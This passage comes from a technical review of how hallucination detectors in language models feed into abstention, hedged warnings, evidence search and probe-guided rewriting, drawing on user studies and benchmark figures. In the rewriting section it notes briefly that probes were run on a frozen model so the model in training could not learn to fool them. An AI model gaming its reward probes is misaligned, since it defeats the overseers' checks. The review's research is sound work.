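In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, an abstention reward of −1 made abstaining no better than being wrong, and the model answered nearly every question. When the reward was raised to −0.9, the model should still have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right, but the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further made little difference.

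Terven and colleagues point out a likely obstacle in this kind of training. If every response the algorithm compares attempts an answer, a higher penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally, and the comparison cancels it out. The model gets a direct signal about the penalty only from questions where it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains. They don't claim that this explains their own mixed results.

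Their experiments with Qwen3-14B show the difference in control. When the requested confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the coverage of a model trained to respond to that request fell by only about 2 points on TriviaQA. Their separate answer selector, described in the previous section, cut coverage from about 41% to 21%, and its error rate fell from 16.2% to 11.3%.

An operator can adjust a threshold outside the model by changing one number, without changing the model. A model trained to abstain is harder to adjust because it produces no answer to the questions it declines, so adding a probe can make it decline more often but not less. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL model, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but its coverage couldn't exceed that of the trained model alone.

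The threshold gives fine control only if the scores are well spread out. For comparison, Terven and colleagues used a filter based on Qwen3-14B's own judgement. It released 40% of the answers at a requested confidence of 0.65 but only two of 2,000 at 0.85.

Training still has some promise. *Honesty over Accuracy* uses training prompts that state the penalty for a wrong answer. The model described in the previous section, which He and colleagues trained with explicit confidence targets, abstained much more often as the target rose. For now, though, a threshold outside the model seems safer for an operator whose stakes vary.

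### Questions that have no answer

A model can be wrong about a question that has an answer, such as the year a court decided a real case. Other questions can't be answered because the premise is false, the event is in the future, or the document containing the answer is missing. Studies of abstention often use these unanswerable questions, so their results don't necessarily apply to ordinary fabrication.

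Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer such questions anyway. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. Just before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible next token. The researchers calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin phrases like "I don't know". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

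The margin helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUC of 0.81, but it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones. That rate ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find out where the decision came from, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. Only a small group of components, typically about 5%, mattered. Those that push the model towards answering are mostly in earlier layers, while those that push it towards abstaining mostly act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

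Strengthening the components that make the model abstain reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. This change inside the model produced the same kind of tradeoff as moving a threshold.

A small classifier that used each component's contribution separately decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points more than the model's own margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published averages fit an even split between answerable and unanswerable questions, which would mean that unsupported answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering questions that the model had needlessly declined.

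The particular circuit may matter less than having some trained detector. HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full activations, averaged about 79% on the same test. But training alone wasn't enough, since a classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit averaged 69%, no better than the untrained margin.

Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study. Their classifier might detect a false premise in a lawyer's question, but nobody has shown that it would detect when the model gets a real citation wrong. If a question has a false premise, the system should decline or correct the premise, because neither a search nor a stronger model can supply the requested answer. If the model merely lacks the answer, declining withholds something that another source could provide.

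### Counting the right answers that are lost

A lower error rate doesn't show what is lost when the system abstains. Measuring that requires examining the answers it would otherwise have given. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) does this for Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method that uses only prompts, without access to activations. The model lists the information needed to answer a question, rates its confidence in each piece, and answers only if its average confidence is high enough.

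Şenol tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. With the main version of the method and a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9%.

Each model declined about 100 questions on average. When the same model had to answer these questions, it got only 31% of them wrong. On the other 69%, the user lost a right answer, which is more than two right answers lost for each error caught. Declining questions at random would have caught an error 13% of the time, so the method was about 2.4 times better than chance. Two variants of the method did slightly better, catching an error in 34% and 36% of the questions they declined.

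Şenol also ran the method on 300 harder, open-ended questions with five of the models. The next table compares both results with the SimpleQA experiment by Obeso and colleagues, in net changes per 1,000 questions.

| Test | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 549 | 454 | 116 | 0.26 |
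| Natural Questions, self-questioning | 412 | 138 | 32 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA, self-questioning | 131 | 42 | 82 | 2.0 |

The last column also shows how much harm a wrong answer must do, relative to the good a right answer does, before declining is worthwhile. On TruthfulQA, the harm must be at least twice the good. On the other two tests, about a quarter is enough. Both self-questioning rows use the same method, and much of the difference between them is probably due to the models being wrong three times as often on the Natural Questions set. Declining is therefore most attractive for weak models and hard questions. For a strong model on ordinary questions, where most alarms are false, it is a poor default unless errors are very harmful.

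These ratios describe everything a method withheld, and a stricter or looser threshold would change them. Self-questioning leaves little room for adjustment because the models' stated confidence was clustered near the top of the scale. Thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 all gave about 94% coverage.

Telling a model to be careful can also make it abstain needlessly. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, instructed three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined one of ten questions that the supplied text clearly answered. An external gate, which checked whether repeated answers agreed and matched the text, blocked none of the ten. But when two sources contradicted each other, the gate let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini pick a side on seven of ten questions, because their answers were consistent and appeared in the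 text. Ten questions of each kind are too few to estimate rates, but the gate's failure resembles the consistent errors that repeated sampling misses.

### What users do with "I don't know"

All of these calculations give an abstention a value of zero, but its actual value depends on what the user does next. A lawyer who gets no citation from the system and looks it up in a legal database loses a few minutes. Someone who turns to a less reliable source may end up with a worse answer than the one the system withheld.

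*Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of people using an AI tool for policy and development research, found that participants reacted to refusals with both appreciation and impatience. One said that "I don't know" was "half of the answer" they were looking for, and another valued the tool's honesty. A third didn't want "no answer" to be an option, and said of repeated refusals, "I'm just going to go and use Google." These are opinions from users of one specialised tool, so they don't show how often people leave or whether they find a correct answer elsewhere.

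Participants also suggested making refusals more useful. One compared the tool to an honest person who doesn't know something but can point to where the information is. Others wanted help rephrasing the question. One proposed replacing "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this", which is friendlier but gives the user less reason to look elsewhere. For the lawyer, a refusal that names the case and suggests a database to check would be much more useful than "I don't know".

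## Does it help to give the answer with a warning?

A warning helps people reject some wrong answers, but it also leads them to reject some right ones. In one experiment on medical questions, starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but" raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the system was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the system was right. Whether a warning helps overall depends on how often the flagged answers are wrong and whether the reader can check them.

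### Turning a score into a warning

A system can express doubt through the wording of the answer ("I'm not sure, but I think the case is..."), a number ("70% likely to be correct") or a visual mark on the doubtful words.

The easiest warning to produce is a number. If a calibrated detector gives a citation a 30% chance of being fabricated, the system can display "70% likely to be correct". The raw score can't be used this way, because when 5% of items are fabricated, an item flagged by the LoRA probe still has a 73% chance of being sound.

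Readers may misunderstand a confidence figure even when it is correct. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to check it themselves.

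To express uncertainty in an answer, the designer needs a phrase for each range of scores. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used two cut-offs to choose between "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure".

How often people rely on an answer depends a lot on the exact phrase that introduces it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

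These rates are only a rough guide to what a phrase conveys, since someone might think an answer is probably right and still look it up. But they suggest that "I'm not sure" is much too strong a warning for an alarm that is wrong 73% of the time. "I'm fairly sure, but I couldn't confirm this citation" would fit better.

The designer of a visual mark can highlight everything that scores above a threshold or colour the whole text on a scale. The designer also has to decide how much text each mark covers. A highlight on two digits of a date shows exactly where the problem is, but a reader may not see which claim is in doubt.

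### Do models' own words match their confidence?

It would be simpler to let the model choose its own hedges, but this only works if its wording matches its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to measure this match. A language model rates how decisive each assertion sounds, and the metric compares this rating with the answering model's confidence in the assertion. The final score is an average over several levels of confidence, each weighted equally. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. Because of the equal weighting, a model that sounds certain about everything would score about 0.5 even if it was usually confident.

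Most of the evidence suggests that the match is poor. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's ordinary explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The models' internal confidence, computed from token probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of that information did not reach them. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

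That study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old now. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, but most of it is about confidence stated as a number. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, those numbers were far too high.

Another option is to add hedges after the model writes its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites answers to fit a separate confidence score. Across several models and benchmarks, its wording matched confidence better than that of models prompted to hedge. But the result is only as good as the confidence score. If a model is confident about an invented court case, wording that reflects its confidence will make the error more convincing. A detector trained on labelled errors could catch some of these cases, which is a reason to base the hedge on its score.

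### Experiments with uncertain wording

None of the experiments with people described here tested warnings from a white-box detector. In most of them, the researchers placed the warnings at random or by hand. This is a good way to measure how people react to a warning, but it doesn't show how well a real detector's warnings would work.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most of them couldn't answer from memory. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of those groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The hedges were placed at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be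 wrong than any other. Participants could use any other source.

People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for the group with first-person hedges. The group with impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not significantly better than no hedges. People who never saw the AI's answers did best, at 74.2%, but this is partly because the AI was wrong half the time.

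These totals don't make clear whether people caught more errors or just trusted everything less. A first-person hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right.

The hedges may also have affected how people treated the other answers. In the first-person group, people got 73.6% of the questions right when the AI's answer had no hedge and 75.7% when it did. Both figures are about 10 points higher than in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing some hedges apparently made people more careful with every answer. (The figures come from separate statistical models, so this comparison is approximate.)

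A real detector's flags could be right more than or less than 50% of the time, the rate in this experiment, depending on the base rate. The table shows how much a hedge would change readers' accuracy on flagged answers. It combines the LoRA probe's precision, calculated earlier, with the effects that Kim and colleagues measured for hedged answers.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right | Change with a first-person hedge | Change with an impersonal hedge |
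|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | +4 points | +6 points |
| 5% | 27% | about 0 | −4 points |
| 1% | 7% | −2 points | −10 points |

The first-person hedge breaks even when about 26% of the flagged answers are wrong, and the impersonal hedge at about 43%. These estimates have wide margins of error and assume people would react to a detector's hedges as they did to random ones. Still, they suggest the same hedge could help readers of a weak model and slightly mislead readers of a strong one.

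The table also treats rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is instead nine times as bad, the first-person hedge becomes worthwhile when the chance of fabrication reaches about 4%, and abstaining becomes better than passing at 10%. Between those thresholds, a hedge is useful and abstaining would be excessive. But the hedge protects people only weakly, since those who saw a hedged wrong answer still got the question wrong 48% of the time.

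Steyvers and colleagues tested whether wording works better when it matches the model's confidence. They varied the hedges independently of the model's confidence, then analysed only the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The analysis only simulates a well-matched system, since no participant used one that always hedged at the right times.

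Even with matched wording, participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Experiments with confidence labels

Warren and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 adults in the United States. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

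On average, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. It was similar for correct and incorrect answers, so the low-confidence label made people slightly more doubtful of an answer whether or not it was wrong. The label can therefore help people catch errors only if the system puts it on incorrect answers.

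The effect might be larger in real use, because participants only rated a screenshot and had no decision to make. But people may use warnings less than they say they want them. In a separate survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. In the experiment, Warren and colleagues thought the labels seemed less effective for medical answers, though they found no significant difference between topics when they tested perceived accuracy.

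After giving their first ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. Their trust then fell more, on average, if they had seen a high-confidence label. This is a reason not to put a "high confidence" label on everything the detector leaves unflagged. The LoRA probe misses 28% of fabrications, and labeling those "high confidence" would encourage readers to trust them. *HoT* (2025) raises a similar concern that highlighting the facts that support an answer may lead people to accept wrong answers.

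### Experiments with highlighted words

Highlights show the reader of a long answer where to look. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether highlights improve decisions. The researchers gave 400 people two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong half the time.

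One group saw words highlighted according to GPT-4o's token probabilities. Words with a probability below about 37% were red, and those between about 37% and 61% were pink. Unlike random hedges, these highlights used a real model's probabilities, although a low token probability is an imperfect sign of error.

| Version of the LSAT advice | Resisted wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
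| No warning | 44% | 66% |
| Highlighted words | 62% | 52% |
| Fixed reminder to verify the answer | 56% | 71% |

The highlights made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People also followed right advice less often, and that drop was nearly as large, though not statistically significant. So they seem mostly to have trusted the advice less, whether or not it was right. Their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw no warning. Resisting wrong advice often didn't help, because their own first answers were right only 36% of the time.

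The fixed reminder did better, although it was the same on every answer and so gave no clue about which ones were wrong. That result may not hold outside a four-question experiment, and Bo and colleagues themselves warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. On the bean-counting task, neither kind of warning improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

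*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 people in total. Participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green over one that marked only the low-scoring parts. They also found the fully coloured answer easier to check than plain text, and trusted the system more.

The experiments didn't measure whether people caught more errors. In the first one, the researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand, using a source text that participants could also see, so the colours were far more reliable than a real detector's would be. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), which seems to report the same experiment, found that people who had initially rated the faulty answer as accurate trusted the system less after seeing the scores. This suggests that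 accurate highlights can correct misplaced trust.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), a study of 148 people, found that removing doubtful content or making it vague led to more trust than highlighting it. But trust alone is a poor measure of success, and hiding the content stops the reader from noticing when the detector has flagged something true.

Real highlights would mark some correct text and miss some false text. *SpanUQ* (2026) gives an idea of how often. Human annotators checked 2,000 short passages from Qwen3-14B's answers, each with an uncertainty label based on repeated sampling. Of the 291 passages labelled highly uncertain, 226 were wrong and 65 were right. Of the other 1,709, about 147 were wrong, because the model had made the same false claim in every sample.

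Highlighting the uncertain stretches would therefore mark about 61% of the errors, and 78% of the highlights would mark actual errors. But a reader who assumed the unmarked text was verified would accept an error in about one in twelve unmarked stretches. These labels don't come from a probe, which might miss different errors.

### When a warning isn't enough

If the answer is hedged, the lawyer still receives the flagged citation when the alarm is false. Hedging adds almost no work for the operator, but the lawyer has to check the citation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent 2.23 minutes on questions with an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes on those without one. First-person hedges raised the share of answers for which people said they had searched the internet from 23% to 34%.

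Many readers don't check, even when they have links to the sources. The groups that saw the AI's answers clicked a link for only about a third of the questions, but said that reading the linked sources had informed about two thirds of their answers. Some may have read only the links' titles. An operator shouldn't assume that a warning will make readers check.

Other readers can't check answers well, even if they try. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that experts testing a system for questions about research papers rarely noticed invented citation details. One expert caught an error only because it was in their own name. The experts found many more hallucinations after receiving a list of error types. A warning such as "I couldn't confirm that this case exists" may therefore be more useful than a general statement of doubt.

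A good score can still help someone who has no way to check. In *Believing without Seeing*, participants judged whether an AI model had correctly answered a question about an image they couldn't see. Computed scores for the quality of the model's explanation improved their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4%. But the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. If the reader can only accept or reject the citation, a warning works much like abstaining, except that the reader makes the decision.

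Warnings also lose value when they appear on most answers. At a base rate of 5%, the LoRA probe would put about eight marks on a memo with 60 checkable items, and only two of them would be right. Frequent doubt can also put people off the system. In the group that saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, the average willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. (A later section covers what happens to professional reviewers who see many false alarms.)

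One remedy is to mark fewer items and suggest what to do about each. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains the concern and suggests responses. In a study with 18 people who had limited resources for checking, it made checking more efficient and less demanding than plain confidence cues did. The study is small, but the idea is sensible. For the lawyer's memo, the system could mark the two or three citations with the highest scores and link each one to a search in a legal database.

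If another program reads the answer, the warning may be lost. Software that extracts case names from the memo would probably keep the name and drop the "I'm not sure, but" before it. Highlights can also disappear when the lawyer pastes the memo into another document as plain text. The system should therefore send the warning in a separate field, as HaluGate's `header` setting does. The receiving program also needs a rule for using the warning, such as holding back any filing that contains a flagged citation, because otherwise it will treat the answer as if it had no warning.

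## When does it pay to look up evidence or rewrite the passage?

Looking up evidence is worthwhile when it corrects more errors than it introduces. Rewriting without new evidence is riskier. In one large experiment, a rewriting system reduced fabrications by 58%, but it supplied the right fact for only 22% of those it caught. It also changed or withdrew nearly every true statement it flagged by mistake.

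### From an alarm to a search

Suppose the detector gives a high score to "decided in 1987" in the lawyer's memo. A system that responds by searching goes through four steps:

1. The score crosses the threshold, and the system pauses the answer.
2. It turns the doubtful claim into a query.
3. It fetches a few passages from a search engine or a legal database.
4. The model reads the passages, then keeps the claim, changes it or removes it.

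In the second step, a query that contains "1987" is more likely to return pages that mention 1987, so it is probably better to search for the date of the decision and leave out the doubtful year.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) describes several existing designs. FLARE searches when a token's probability falls below a threshold, then rewrites the passage. DRAGIN works similarly but ignores common words such as "the", and uses the model's attention to choose words for the query. SeaKR reads the model's internal states and picks the retrieved passage that most reduces the model's uncertainty.

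### Searching always, never or only when in doubt

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested these and many other triggers on Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 questions from each of six datasets and searching Wikipedia by keyword. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. In the table, the selective system searches when an uncertainty measure, such as token entropy, is high. The last three datasets require the model to combine several facts.

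| Questions | Right, never searching | Right, always searching | Right, searching selectively | Searches per question, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

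Selective searching saves many searches only on TriviaQA, where the model often answers correctly without them. There it beat constant searching by 5 points with 72% fewer searches. On most of the other datasets, the model was wrong so often that the trigger fired on nearly every question.

The selective column also slightly overstates performance, because it shows the best of 27 uncertainty measures for each set. The study reports five measures individually, and on TriviaQA they scored 64.0% to 65.0%, barely above never searching.

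These measures need a draft answer, so each triggered search means generating an answer twice. If a share s of questions triggers a search, the selective system generates 1 + s answers and runs s searches per question. Constant searching takes one of each. The selective system is therefore faster only if

time for a search > s / (1 − s) × time for an answer

On TriviaQA, a search would have to take at least 0.39 times as long as an answer. On HotpotQA, it would have to take 99 times as long. (This ignores the extra time the model needs to read the passages.)

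More elaborate triggers gained little. DRAGIN got 66.6% on TriviaQA but averaged 4.1 model calls and 2.06 searches per question, compared with 1.3 and 0.28 for the selective system in the table. SeaKR was good at identifying which simple questions the model could answer alone, but it used about 15 model calls per question on the simpler sets. On Natural Questions it got only 40.6% right, less than the model got without searching. A good trigger evidently isn't enough if the rest of the system uses the passages badly.

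### Deciding before the model answers

A probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the question avoids the wasted draft. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built such a probe for tools in general, including lookups, calculators and code runners. They had six models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, answer 900 training tasks without tools, and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. A linear probe predicted this label on new tasks with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96.

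Based on the probe's score, the system writes the first sentence of the model's response, either "I need to use a tool for this question" or one saying the opposite, and the model continues from there. This cut tool calls by 38%, or 0.48 per task, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the models to use tools sparingly saved almost the same number of calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed.

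On Search-o1, a more realistic search benchmark, the probe reduced searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy. The Llama models only partly followed the inserted sentence, so Sun and colleagues had to force the response format to regain control.

The probe's task was probably easier than it would be with a lawyer's questions. The hardest factual questions were about invented people and events, and a probe might detect these from the unfamiliar names alone. The labels also record only whether the model failed without searching, not whether a search would have helped. That matters little when the tool works, as it usually did here, but a real search engine may find nothing.

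A system can also make this decision between steps of the model's reasoning. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) describes a trigger based on uncertainty at each step. A system using this trigger made 47% fewer searches than one that searched at fixed intervals. It also made 25% fewer than Search-R1, a model trained to choose when to search, while giving answers that overlapped more with the reference answers. Uncertainty about names was a useful signal for people and things that appeared in fewer than 100 documents.

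Customers of closed models can't use triggers that read internal states, as *Fast or Better?* (2025) points out. They can let the model decide when to search, but *Look It Up* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude models sometimes failed to search even when a question required current information. Second searches did not consistently improve accuracy, perhaps because the models made them mainly when the first had failed. When a detector flags a claim, a sensible default may be to run one well-aimed search and then decide whether to withhold the claim.

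### When a search makes the answer worse

On TriviaQA, constant searching made the model less accurate than no searching at all. To see why, let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, g the share of wrong answers that a search corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. A search increases the expected number of right answers when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × h, or

p > h / (g + h)

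The model got 36.4% of the TriviaQA questions wrong without searching and 39.0% wrong when it searched every time. These totals don't determine g and h separately, but if a search corrects between 10% and 40% of wrong answers, the break-even p is between about 40% and 50%. At a base rate of 5%, a passage flagged by the LoRA probe has only a 27% chance of being fabricated, so a search of this quality would do more harm than good even after a flag.

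Better search changes the result. According to the OpenAI figures given earlier, 12.0% of GPT-5.2's answers contained errors without search and 6.1% with it. If we treat each answer as either right or wrong, the same calculation gives a break-even p of at most about 6.5%. That is the worst case, in which search corrects every error but makes as many right answers wrong as the totals allow. At a base rate of 5%, every flag would then be worth a search. At 1%, where a flagged passage has a 7% chance of being fabricated, a search would be close to break-even in the worst case.

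Searching can also stop a model from abstaining when it should. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer them. Models abstained less when given passages, and they often made up an answer when the passages were insufficient. In the lawyer's memo, a search that returns three pages about similar-sounding cases could leave the invented citation in place and make the model more likely to defend it.

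*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examines this with small models and 1,000 questions, each paired with five passages. In one condition, all five passages supported the answer. In another, none contained it, although the search engine had ranked them highly. In a third, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a supporting passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four irrelevant ones.

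*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarizes a study in which models should have abstained when the evidence was missing or misleading. An explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A search that finds nothing is therefore less dangerous than one that finds a bad source.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* studies questions that the evidence only partly covers, where a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. A memo is usually like this. If a search confirms eight of ten citations, the system should keep those and withhold or mark the other two.

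Leaving that decision to the model is risky. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reasoning models may detect that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. Further training reduced this problem, but the models still gave unsupported answers to many such questions. It is safer for separate software to check whether any passage supports the claim, as HaluGate does, and to remove or mark the claim if none does.

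A search may not solve the problem, even when the model initiates it. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) let a model pause to search while solving math problems. The model performed best when it chose not to search. This is probably partly because it searched on harder problems, but the result suggests that a system shouldn't treat an answer as safe just because the model looked something up.

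### Rewriting without a search

Prasad and colleagues' system relies on information already in the model and doesn't search when it answers a user. One probe finds each checkable claim in the text, and a second estimates the chance that the claim is fabricated. The researchers trained both probes on about 5 million claims that Gemma-3-12B generated and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled with the help of web search.

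The system takes the first claim that scores at least 0.7 and prompts the model to maintain, correct or retract it. In the strongest version, the model writes 32 responses. The system picks the most common of the three actions, then uses two further probes to choose the best response of that type. It leaves the original error in the text and adds a correction or retraction after it, with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". The model then continues from there.

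Prasad and colleagues also trained the model to write better corrections, using the probes' scores as the reward. They estimated that probe scores for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for grading by Gemini with web search. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model to make it harder for the model in training to learn to fool them.

The system was tested on 999 prompts about biography, medicine, law and academic citations. In the strongest version, the detector had 85% precision and 56% recall. The table gives averages over three runs, calculated from the published results.

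| Stage | Fabrications per answer | Contribution to the 58% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| After training, without corrections in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections added as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting what the corrections repaired and damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

The detector missed 4.2 of the 9.6 fabrications in the third row. The system fixed 22% of the ones the detector caught and properly retracted another 36%. It mishandled the remaining 42%, for example by correcting the wrong detail.

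Most of the benefit came from the effect of corrections on later text. Corrections had this effect even when most of them failed. The untrained model resolved only about 21% of the fabrications that the detector caught, but adding its attempts to the text reduced fabrications from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer. The number of checkable claims fell by only about 4%, which explains little of the reduction. It would be useful to know whether corrections in random places have the same effect, because if they do, the detector matters less than it seems.

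The corrections sometimes derailed an answer. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the model first corrected a detail and later wrongly retracted the case itself as unfamiliar. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues saw this kind of failure in about 3% of answers.

The 58% figure comes from a model with 12 billion parameters and prompts that encourage specific detail. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of its mistakes probably affected both. In a separate comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers about as often as the original's, but those answers contained no corrections. A lawyer might not want a memo interrupted by about six corrections. The system could perhaps keep the corrections in the version the model reads and show the lawyer a clean copy.

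### What happened to true statements

In practice, the option to maintain a claim gave true statements almost no protection from false alarms. The untrained model, writing one response per alarm, left 29–44% of the wrongly flagged statements unchanged, but after training it left practically none.

The reward explains much of this, because a good correction could earn up to 0.95 and a good retraction up to 0.65, while maintaining a claim earned zero even if the claim was true. The method of choosing among responses also mattered. With 32 responses per alarm, even the untrained model left only 2–4% of these statements unchanged, presumably because "maintain" was rarely the most common choice.

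The damage in this experiment was modest, at about 0.9 true statements per answer, and the 58% figure already counts each one as a new error. If there were fewer fabrications to catch, the benefit would be smaller relative to the damage.

The published counts imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the statements that weren't fabricated. If that rate, the 56% recall and the 58% success rate stayed the same at a base rate of 1%, the system would resolve about 3 fabrications and alter about 18 true statements out of every 1,000 statements. If altering a true statement is as bad as leaving a fabrication, rewriting does more direct harm than good below a base rate of about 5%.

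This calculation leaves out the effect on later text, which could still make the system worthwhile. The system could also do less harm if training rewarded the model for keeping true claims, or if it had to find evidence before changing anything.

### Why finding an error doesn't supply the correction

A detector's score contains much less information than a correction. If "1987" is probably the wrong year for a lawyer's case, the right year could still be any of dozens of others, and the model may not have that information. It can retract the date on the basis of doubt alone, but it needs the right year to correct it.

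In Prasad and colleagues' training data, when the untrained model tried to correct a fabrication, it succeeded 15% of the time, and 73% of its attempts failed to address the main error. But when it chose to retract one, it did so properly 69% of the time. The comparison is rough because the model didn't make the two choices on the same claims.

Activations help in choosing among possible corrections. When the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each alarm, using activation probes to pick one resolved 34% of the caught fabrications, compared with 22% when using the model's own written grades and 17% with a single response. But a probe can't pick the right correction if none of the responses contains it.

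Another idea is to change the activations directly. If a probe finds a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, pushing the model along that direction might make it answer correctly. Roy and colleagues tested this, which researchers call activation steering, on the seven small models from their detector comparison. They subtracted the average activations for one group of answers from those for the other. They then added a multiple of the result, v, to the model's activations just before it began to answer:

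new activation = old activation + α × v

Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and α. The six values of α ranged from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

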